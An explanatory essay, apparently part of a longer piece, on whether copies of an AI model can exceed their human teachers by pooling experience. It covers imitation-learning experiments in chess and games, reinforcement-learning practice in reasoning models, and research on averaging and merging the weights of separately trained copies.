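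Even separately built models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. Shared mistakes make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Copies that start with the same weights should share even more mistakes, at least until separate experience has changed them.

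### The chess experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their theorem on chess. They trained three small networks, each with 50 million weights, on games from the website Lichess, whose records for the period contained about a billion games. One network's training data included only players rated up to 1000, another's up to 1300, and the third's up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in a text record of each game, without being given a board, the rules or any reward for winning. To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three strengths of the chess program Stockfish. A network that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

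At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 played at roughly 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93% against them, so the first network was far better than anyone it had learned from. At ordinary temperature the advantage disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

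The improvement came mostly from a few decisive positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if they each blunder differently, the sensible moves win the vote.

The network capped at 1500 didn't surpass its teachers, and the researchers think this is because the teachers were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, players up to 1500 chose less varied moves than the weaker groups did. On this account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes frequent mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. A simpler possibility is that a network of this size can't play much above 1500 without being shown the board, since all three networks finished near that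 rating.

The experiment shows an imitator beating amateurs after its developers removed every stronger player from the data, which is far from showing that an imitator can surpass the best individual human. The authors say that it gives no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. Copies of the network also couldn't get the same gain by training on one another's play. Training has already combined the human players' votes before the developer makes the copies, and the copies would all vote the same way in a second round.

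### Specialists and combined facts

Later work looked for ways models could surpass their teachers without relying on the teachers' mistakes being random. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could know about it beforehand, and had simulated experts write about it. They first reproduced the voting effect. Each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, yet a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly. About twenty experts agreed on each true answer, while the other eighty were split among many false ones.

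Next they gave the experts specialities. Most people may share the same wrong idea about a point of law, but lawyers write more about law than other people do, so the training text can still lean towards the truth. For two experts *a* and *b*, the condition for beating both is that

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0,

where *r* is an expert's score on a question and *g* is that expert's share of the text about it. In other words, whoever knows more about a subject must also write more about it. With enough experts who kept to their own subjects, the model was almost always right, even when each of them knew only 1% of the facts.

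This condition fits pooling better than the vote does. Copies that have spent a year with dentists, shipping agents and restaurants could meet it if each one mostly writes about its own trade. Without outside experience, though, copies all have the same score on every question, so *r*ₐ − *r*_b is always zero and the condition fails.

In the hardest test, the model had to state facts that no expert knew. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that town, and the model had to say who governs the person's birthplace. It answered correctly 34% of the time, and over 60% of the time when it wrote out the middle step, compared with 20% for guessing from word associations. So an imitator can combine what different specialists know, though less reliably than it can repeat what one of them knows. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover discovering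 skills that none of the experts had.

### Byrnes on learning how to learn

People discover new skills by learning for years. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote the LessWrong post about Joe and his month of mathematics, argued in March 2026 that an imitator would not learn to do this by watching people learn, even if it watched many of them.

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. He imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to predict this program's moves as the program improves at the game Breakout over a million rounds. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play another ten million moves. The original program would have kept finding better tactics. Byrnes thinks the transformer would stay near the best play it had seen, even if it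 had access to the entire history.

The reason is the same as with Joe's brain. The original's weights changed millions of times, each change building on earlier ones, and a frozen transformer would have to reproduce all of that in the temporary calculations it makes while choosing a move. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, find the one it was watching and run it, but a real transformer is limited to what its fixed stack of layers can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a learner will know after millions of steps is to run that learner, and anyone who does so is no longer relying on imitation.

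Much of the discussion that followed was about models taking notes. One commenter pointed out that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass through its layers. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model trained on data containing no linear algebra is given linear algebra textbooks to read. Every sentence explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of others, and because the model's weights don't change, the ideas are all still new to it each time it produces a word. He predicted that the model would never extend the subject, however long its notes became. The commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

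Another reader thought the problem was with transformers, not imitation, and suggested that a network that carried a very large internal memory from one step to the next might imitate a learner. Byrnes accepted this in principle but didn't believe anyone could train such a network in practice.

He also proposed a simple test, training the imitator on a record that ends while the teacher is still improving and seeing whether the imitator keeps improving past that point. A reader offered a published experiment as a counterexample but then conceded that its graph didn't show this, since the imitator had probably also seen the teacher's later, better play. Byrnes knew of no convincing positive result.

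That leaves loops in which developers collect a model's records and train it on them. Byrnes's post left open whether such a loop could work. In the comments he said that, if one did, the learning would come from the loop and not from imitation. He also made the stronger claim that no closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. Some people at Anthropic have been more confident. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and that the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Byrnes's argument about frozen weights doesn't rule out a solution that changes the weights. His stronger claim covers only closed systems, not copies that learn from the outside world.

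### A million weeks of experience

A commenter then made the case for pooling to Byrnes. Humanity built its knowledge over many lifetimes, the commenter wrote, because each generation learned what it could and taught the next. The commenter imagined a million instances of a future Claude model each gathering a week's experience, which Anthropic would use to train the following model a month later. A million working weeks is about 500 forty-year careers. The commenter asked whether the lack of learning within one model's lifetime would still be a limitation.

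Byrnes doubted that the scheme would work. He first said that training a model on its own words would only narrow it towards its most probable outputs. Someone else pointed out that, with enough samples at the ordinary temperature of 1, the model wouldn't change at all, and Byrnes agreed that narrowing needs a temperature below 1. He thought it more promising to let the model think for a while, produce a finished piece of work, and train only on that. He said this might help a little, but sooner or later the model would make a mistake, become confident of it through training, and build further mistakes on it, getting "dumber and dumber" in the long run.

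Experiments published since then have produced this kind of decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes training a model with its own majority answers as the answer key. The model improved at first, then rapidly got worse. The answer key had been growing less accurate before the decline, so each round of training taught the model more errors. Performance stayed stable when the researchers hid the wrong entries in the key, but they could do that only because they knew the right answers.

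Pooling may make the problem worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and went wrong with 512 or more. It attributes the difference to how reward adds up. A habit that shifts every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for a certain number or format, is rewarded on every problem at once, while knowledge about one problem is rewarded only on that problem. The ledgers of a thousand firms would supply a very large set of problems, so a bad habit common to all the copies could receive a great deal of reward.

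Errors are much less likely to build up if something outside the model catches them. The programs in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* kept improving from round to round because the strict check threw out code that failed to run properly. A reader cited a successful mathematical system as evidence against Byrnes, who objected that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people invented mathematics without one. His objection is fair as a point about whether models learn as people do, but a developer who wants copies to pass the human limit can use any checker that works.

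Another commenter thought that Byrnes's prediction didn't apply to copies doing real work, because they would run experiments, collect new data and have people review the results. The commenter added that developers should train on the papers and textbooks from such work, since nobody would expect a schoolchild to become a scientist by reading a million raw lab notebooks. In bookkeeping, some work is easy to check. A thousand copies could compare accounts with bank statements every night and learn from the results. But it may take years to find out whether a firm set aside enough for customers who won't pay, and until then the copies have only one another's opinions to learn from.

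## Systems that began as imitators and practised past their teachers: Go, StarCraft and reasoning models

Games provide the closest thing to a real test of pooling. Developers trained networks to copy human players, then had many copies practise at once and used all the results to update one set of weights. They also rewarded winning, so the networks stopped being pure imitators as soon as practice began. Developers now train language models in much the same way.

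### AlphaGo

Google DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human moves, using 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. After three weeks it predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. They then copied its weights into a second network, which played against earlier versions of itself, 128 games at a time. After each batch, training made the network slightly more likely to repeat its moves from games it won and slightly less likely to repeat its moves from games it lost. This penalised some good moves in lost games, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins.

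The practice took one day and 10,000 batches. By the end, the second network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. A single copy playing the same 1.28 million games one after another at the same pace would have needed about four months. The network improved by learning from the score at the end of each game, and pooling shortened the time this took.

On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues used, an 80% win rate makes a player only roughly one amateur rank stronger than the opponent. On their own, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which were at strong amateur level. AlphaGo reached professional strength only when its developers added a search through possible future moves. The search relied on another network to estimate who was winning. That network also learned from pooled practice, using 30 million positions, each from a different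 self-play game. In October 2015 the full system beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

The search worked better with candidate moves from the imitator than with moves from the stronger, practised network. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reward training pushes a network towards a single move.

DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero entirely through self-play, without human games, and it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0. This showed that imitation was a convenient starting point in Go but not a necessary one.

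### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is harder to learn by trial and error. Each player runs an economy and an army in real time, sees only part of the map, and makes thousands of decisions before finding out who has won. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%, and then 16,000 winning games rated above 6,200. The imitator had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's official server, higher than 84% of human players.

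Twelve agents, each with its own weights, then practised in a league that also included saved earlier versions of the agents. Nine of the twelve were there only to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once. A central machine used the results to update that agent's weights, and the machines running the matches fetched the new weights every ten seconds. The main agents were in the top 0.5% of players after 27 days and the top 0.2% after 44 days, when their ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275 depending on which of the game's three races they played.

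About 90,000 people were ranked on the European server, so roughly 180 were still ahead of AlphaStar. Two of the three final agents also had ratings below 6,200, the minimum player rating for the best games they had copied. AlphaStar far surpassed most of the players it had imitated, but not the best of them.

The published figure for years of play, from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), is for an earlier version, in which each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days. Two hundred years is 1.75 million hours, or about 22 working lives of 80,000 hours each. This version beat two professionals 5–0, but it could read the details of every visible unit without moving a camera around the map, which people have to do. One of the professionals then beat a prototype that had to use the camera and had trained for only seven days.

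Human examples remained useful long after the imitation stage. In smaller trial runs, an agent that practised from scratch reached a rating of only 149 on an internal scale, while an imitator that had never practised scored 936. Practice raised the imitator to just 1,020 when the researchers let it drift away from human play, to 1,400 when they penalised it for drifting, and to 1,540 when they also rewarded it for following strategies from human games. Vinyals and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that already fights well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will do worse at first, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. Human games gave it examples of those steps.

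This is awkward for anyone who expects imitation to act as a cap. Staying fairly close to human play made AlphaStar's practice more productive.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, never copied people, but it is relevant here because it pooled experience on such a large scale. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* quotes the system's developers as saying it used "no human data". OpenAI (2019) put its total experience at about 45,000 years of play in ten months, more than 500 human lifetimes. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The developers had simplified the game somewhat, for example by allowing only 17 of its 117 characters.

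A person who needed 500 lifetimes to master a game would be a very slow learner, but OpenAI Five supports the idea that enough copies can make up for slow learning, as long as experience is plentiful.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also measured how pooling more experience affected training. For each update, the system averaged the weight changes from up to 1,536 chips. In small test runs, putting eight times as much experience into each update made early training only about 2.5 times as fast.

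Training also slowed markedly when the copies' records came from a version of the network about eight updates old, a delay of only a few minutes. Early in the project, copies sent in their records only after finishing a whole game. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and the records were often useless or harmful. Using each record two or three times could halve the speed of training, and using it eight times could prevent the network from ever playing competently.

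During the ten months of training, the developers changed the network or the game more than twenty times, carrying the weights over each time to avoid starting again. When they later trained a new network from scratch with all the final settings, it needed only two months and beat the old one in over 98% of games. Some of that advantage came from having better settings throughout. Still, a model that accumulates experience through years of changing tax rules and software might also end up worse than one retrained from scratch.

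### How language models practise

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. They begin as imitators, because the first stage of their training is mostly predicting human text. Developers then have them practise on problems that a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists passing software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores as examples of what such a program can measure.

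The most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. Identical copies make several attempts at the same problem.
2. A checking program gives each attempt *xᵢ* a reward *rᵢ*, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average *r̄* and divides by the standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how much the rewards vary: *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / *σ*.
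4. It moves the weights in the direction Σ *Aᵢ* ∇log *p*(*xᵢ*), which makes attempts with a positive *Aᵢ* more likely and the others less likely.
5. Every copy receives the new weights and moves on to more problems.

Suppose eight copies try to reconcile an account and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. All the copies had the same weights when they made their attempts, so this is pooling in lock-step.

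*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that the feedback gives every part of an attempt the same score, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. As in the games, training has to average over many attempts to tell the two apart.

### New ability or better reliability?

AlphaGo's practised network played better than the imitator but suggested less varied moves. In 2025 researchers reported a similar effect in language models and began debating whether practice teaches the models anything new.

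*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. It counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right, a measure known as pass@*k*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, with 128 attempts at each, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more before training than after. In another run, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

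To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the models' working on some of the hardest problems. For most of them, the untrained models had reached at least one answer by sound reasoning. The researchers concluded that practice makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did let it solve more problems.

"Could already find" is generous. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, but few employers would say that a person with a 1% success rate can do the job.

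Later tests of ordinary training have mostly agreed with Yue and colleagues, though some were very small. *What Broke & Why* reports that training a model with 14 billion parameters raised its first-attempt score on 30 problems by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score with 64 attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with one billion parameters through its training on school arithmetic. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but the test had only 128 problems, so the increase amounts to about three of them and is weak evidence of new ability. The internal signals that marked planted arithmetic errors also didn't become clearer during training.

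Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models and found that ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then added a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, followed by more practice. Three rounds of this raised the share by 9.8 points over the original models. The worked solutions gave the copies a few first successes on problems they had always failed, and practice could then build on those.

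The clearest evidence of new ability comes from an artificial puzzle. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to shorten strings of letters one step at a time. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". They then set problems too long to solve this way within the model's output limit, and rewarded only correct final answers. During practice, the model discovered shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", and reused them on later problems. At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after practice it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

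Imitating only the successful attempts worked faster at first but soon levelled off. It also taught the model any invalid steps in those attempts. GRPO discouraged such steps because they were more common in the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar expansion when they trained an existing language model to simplify logic circuits.

These shortcuts were new to the model, but they combined rules it had already learned. The problems were also hard mainly because of the limit on length. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that researchers who find new abilities often use synthetic tasks, which are easier to control. But *KARL* (2026) reports gains on more practical work. After training, its knowledge agents scored higher regardless of how many attempts they had, and they solved some tasks they had never solved before.

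Copies that practise the same problems separately may not learn much from one another, whether the gains are in ability or reliability. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that independent training runs tend to improve on the same problems. Copies would have more to share if they practised different things.

On long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the proof less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. If practice raises that rate to 99.9%, the model will succeed 37% of the time, even though it may not have learned any new kind of step. Before the practice, 256 or even a million attempts would almost certainly all have failed, so testing would not have shown that the model could produce the proof. Real models can catch some of their own mistakes,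 which makes the contrast less extreme, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long task.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI has since helped solve problems that no mathematician had solved. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, which is probably more than people have ever written in it. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted every step. A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann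 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

These results show that a system which starts by imitating people can contribute more than people already know. We can learn less from them about pooling. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the joint work of a model and an expert. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he chose the direction of the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude supplied a key suggestion towards the end.

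There seems to be no public breakdown of how much of Claude's ability came from reading mathematics, from practice on problems with checkable answers, and from the computing it used during the search. Practice probably mattered a good deal, since Lean can provide the kind of score that GRPO needs. But parallel work, which isn't pooling, could also have contributed a lot to the 17 million lines of proof.

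### Where practice is slow

Games and formal proofs are unusually well suited to practice. A copy can restart from the same point as often as its developers like, a program can score the result exactly, and thousands of attempts can run at once because they take place entirely on computers. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any continuous contest between two teams that could run in hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations. OpenAI warned that collecting so much experience could be impractical outside games and simulations.

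Some bookkeeping meets these conditions. The ledger is a file and copies can check their work against the bank statement, so a thousand of them could retry last March's accounts all night. Chasing late payments is different because a copy that writes to a customer can't take the letter back and try a friendlier one. It may have to wait two months to see whether the money arrives, and even then the customer might have paid without a letter.

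If a thousand firms each sent 100 such letters a month, they would get about 1.2 million results a year, roughly as many as AlphaGo got from a day of practice games. That day's training also included 10,000 updates to AlphaGo. If each update to the bookkeepers had to wait two months for replies, 10,000 updates would take more than 1,600 years. An imitator that already writes sensible letters should need far fewer updates. The developer could also update it more often by using older replies or reusing the same ones, although both slowed OpenAI Five's training.

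Another option is to simulate the customers. OpenAI trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation and then had it turn a real block, so skills can carry over when the simulation is accurate enough. But a block's movement is much easier to simulate than the behaviour of someone who is short of money. After a million practice letters, the copies might be very good at getting simulated customers to pay without being much better at getting real ones to.

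## Experiments on averaging the weights of separately trained copies

In the games, every copy's results went into one set of weights within seconds or minutes. Copies that do bookkeeping for firms with private ledgers would have to train separately and merge their weights later. How much of their learning the merged model keeps depends mostly on how long they trained apart and how different their work was.

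### Why averaging can work at all

Two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order. Suppose one unit in a digit-reading network detects loops and another detects straight strokes. If an engineer swaps the two units along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before. But if the engineer averages the original and swapped versions weight by weight, each of the two units becomes half a loop detector and half a stroke detector. Networks that start from different random weights almost always end up with their units in different orders, so averaging them usually produces a network that performs poorly.

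*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) reports an experiment that averaged the weights of pairs of small networks, each trained on its own 600 images of handwritten digits. When both networks had started from the same random weights, the average had a much lower error on the full image collection than either network alone, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones.

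Networks with a common start tend to end up in the same region of low error, even if they share little of their training. In that region, weights between those of two good networks also work well. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes sibling networks that saw the same data, in the same order up to a certain point and in different orders afterwards. Even when the siblings split early in training, a straight line of low-error networks connected them at the end. For networks with no common start, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that engineers can rearrange the units to match before averaging. Copies of a chatbot don't need this because they share their entire first training stage.

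### Averaging and adding

McMahan and colleagues called their method federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a group of devices. Device *k* trains on its own *n*ₖ examples and returns its new weights *w*ₖ. The server then calculates

*w*_new = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ,

where *n* is the total number of examples, so a device with more data counts for more.

A second method works with task vectors. A task vector is the change in weights that training on one task produces, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The developer adds the vectors to the starting weights:

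θ_new = θ₀ + λ Σ τᵢ.

With *N* copies, setting λ to 1/*N* gives the plain average. A larger λ keeps more of each change, and developers usually choose λ by testing several values.

In a simplified example, a single weight controls how strongly the word "fuel" on an invoice pushes it towards "cost of sales". A haulage firm's copy raises this weight by 0.6 and a taxi firm's copy raises it by 0.4, because both firms burn fuel to provide the service they sell. The average change is +0.5, which suits both firms. But a law firm treats fuel as a travel expense, so its copy lowers the weight by 0.6. Averaging or summing this change with the haulage firm's gives zero, so the merged model loses what each copy learned, an effect researchers call interference. A model trained on both firms' records could learn that the right category depends on the type of business. Neither copy needed to learn this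 from its own firm's records, so combining their weights is unlikely to produce it.

If the two lessons change different weights, they don't conflict. Averaging would halve each change, but adding the changes with λ = 1 would keep both in full.

### The founding experiments

McMahan and colleagues wanted to improve phone software, such as keyboards that predict the next word, without collecting what people typed. They divided images of digits among 100 simulated phones. In each round, ten phones trained their own copies of a network, and the researchers averaged the copies. The averaged network reached 99% accuracy in 18 rounds when every phone had a random mixture of digits, and in 173 rounds when most phones had only two of the ten digits. So averaging can combine copies that have learned quite different things, but here it took almost ten times as many rounds.

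A larger test used posts from more than 500,000 social media authors, treating each author as a separate device. When each device trained on all its text before averaging, the model reached the target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when averaging followed every step. But in a test on the lines of Shakespeare's characters, progress could stall or reverse when each character's copy trained for a very long time between rounds of averaging.

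In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 copies of an image model on the same photographs, varying settings such as the size of each training step. They averaged the copies' weights only once, after training had finished. The best single copy classified 80.38% of the test images correctly. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97%, but adding a copy to the average only if it improved accuracy on held-out images gave 81.03%. Because all 72 copies were trained on the same photographs, this is little evidence about combining copies trained on different subjects.

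In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of an image model on eight different tasks, including reading traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs, then added together the resulting weight changes, called task vectors. Models that combined two tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the separate copies' accuracy, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, meaning the tasks changed the weights in mostly unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues think this is why the tasks interfered so little with each other.

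### How many specialists fit into one model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, later merged between two and ten specialists by two methods and found that performance stopped improving after about four to six. With one method, the score on commonsense questions rose from 64.5 with two specialists to 71.1 with six, then fell to 69.9 with ten.

Individual skills can suffer more than that. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model merged by adding task vectors scored 43.7 on coding with two skills, 36.5 with three and 34.0 with four. The coding specialist alone scored 38.5, so the merged model was worse at coding than the specialist once a third skill was added.

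The largest study is by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, who tested 10,866 merged models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their nine specialists covered areas of mathematics, science and coding. The average error after merging *k* specialists closely followed

*L*(*k*) = *L*_∞ + *A* / (*k* + *b*),

where *A* and *b* are constants for a given model size. Six specialists were enough for about 90% of the improvement that all nine brought. Larger models also merged better. With all nine specialists, the average error was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion parameters.

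The limit *L*_∞ is especially important when there are very many copies. According to the theory behind the formula, it is approximately the error of a model with weights θ₀ + *c*μ, where μ is the mean of all the specialists' changes and *c* is a fixed scale. Adding specialists therefore brings the merged model closer to what they have in common. The average error can keep falling while the merged model retains less of what any one specialist learned alone.

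The limit depends on the merging method, though. *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found that as more specialists are merged, their combined weight changes collapse into a few directions. Counteracting this improved results by more than 10% for merges of up to 20 image specialists.

### What survives a merge

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, tested directly whether knowledge that both copies share survives averaging better than knowledge that only one has. They marked photographs with small patches that gave away what each photograph showed. One copy learned to use coloured patches and the other patches of grey noise. Averaging left their general ability to recognise photographs intact, but the ability to use either kind of patch faded quickly as the other copy's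 share of the average grew. When both copies had learned the same patches, the averaged model could still use them.

Merging can lose most of the facts that the copies learned. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained two copies of a language model on separate sets of facts, and they could recall 94.4% of them before merging. Averaging the copies' weight changes reduced recall to 20.5%. TIES, a popular method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether to raise or lower a weight, reduced it to 25.6%. A third method limited in advance how far each copy could move any weight, so that the two sets of changes could later be added without loss. It preserved 86.6% of the facts, but when four copies were merged, some of the copies lost what they had learned.

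Merging seems most likely to lose surprising facts. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) took 639 questions that a small model had got wrong and trained a separate set of weight changes to correct each answer. They then merged these changes in random groups. Corrections survived more often when the original model had given the right answer nearly as high a probability as its top wrong answer. This is a problem for pooling discoveries, which are worth sharing because other copies wouldn't have guessed them. One example is the discovery that a bank lists every refund twice.

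### Merging compared with training on everything

A developer who has all the records can skip merging and train one model on the whole collection. For a few related skills, the two approaches often give similar results. *Multi-task Code LLMs* (2026) compares them for writing and summarising computer code. A model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 1.26% of the specialists' performance when trained on both tasks together, but about 7% with the best merging methods. Larger models did better with merging. *Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports a 1.84% advantage for merging over joint training, which the paper attributes partly to tasks disrupting one another when a model learns them together.

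Merging is particularly convenient for specialists trained by reinforcement learning. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) points out that joint training would require developers to run every practice environment and grader in parallel. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), developers found that practising several skills together made their model worse at following instructions, so they trained three specialists and merged them. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes merging as a way for teams to build specialists independently.

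Comparisons like these have tested only a few specialists, often in closely related subjects. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between merging and joint training, but all its specialists trained on parts of the same benchmark. The results don't show whether merging would match joint training across thousands of professions.

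### How long copies can stay apart

Longer training makes better specialists but can make them harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that image specialists averaged 88.4% accuracy after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048. But three common merging methods produced models that were about 3% more accurate when the specialists had trained for only 256 steps. Language specialists showed the same pattern.

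The mathematics explains why. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of copy *i*'s error at the starting weights, and let *H*ᵢ describe how that gradient changes as the weights move. After *m* small steps of size η, the copy's weights have changed by approximately

τᵢ ≈ −η*m* *g*ᵢ + η² [*m*(*m* − 1)/2] *H*ᵢ*g*ᵢ.

Averaging the first term loses nothing, as with the single training step behind Hinton's argument. Averaging the second term gives a different result from joint training, because each *H*ᵢ depends on that copy's own data. This difference grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the useful first term grows only linearly. The difference is also larger when the copies' work varies more. *Model Merging* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why merging fully trained specialists worked no better than merging specialists that had gone through their data only once.

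Copies can train separately for longer if a better method is used to merge them. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained specialists in five areas for between 0.25 and 5 times the ideal length. Simple averaging deteriorated sharply when the specialists had overtrained, but methods that discard many of the weight changes worked best on specialists trained well past the ideal point.

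Merging more than once also helps. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a single merge with five merges spread over the same total amount of training. The specialists covered four areas, including mathematics and safety. Five merges gave a better average score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and method. For one model merged by simple addition of task vectors, the average rose from 0.706 to 0.857, but the score for following instructions fell from 0.583 to 0.375. The paper's own method gives extra weight to the skills that the last merge damaged most, and it performed about as well with eleven tasks as with seven.

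Developers who train one large model across distant data centres merge far more often. In DiLoCo, each centre trains a copy on its own portion of the data for a set number of steps, and then the copies synchronise. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that the system treats the copies' combined change as a new gradient and gives it momentum, so each merge also continues in the direction of earlier ones. This works much better than plain averaging.

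The standard interval between synchronisations in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) was 30 steps. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results with this method. At longer intervals, the error rose as the interval grew, though less so for larger models. The best interval may change during training, and *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts it accordingly. The copies also don't have to match exactly. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) synchronised theirs only approximately and made progress comparable to the standard method in models with up to about a billion parameters.

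### Ten thousand courses

The lecture notes in daniliants-com.pages.dev's *Hinton* describe another version of Hinton's picture of students who share weights, in which ten thousand copies each take a different course and then average their weights. Nobody seems to have run this experiment at anything near that scale, but smaller experiments suggest that the result depends on when the copies average.

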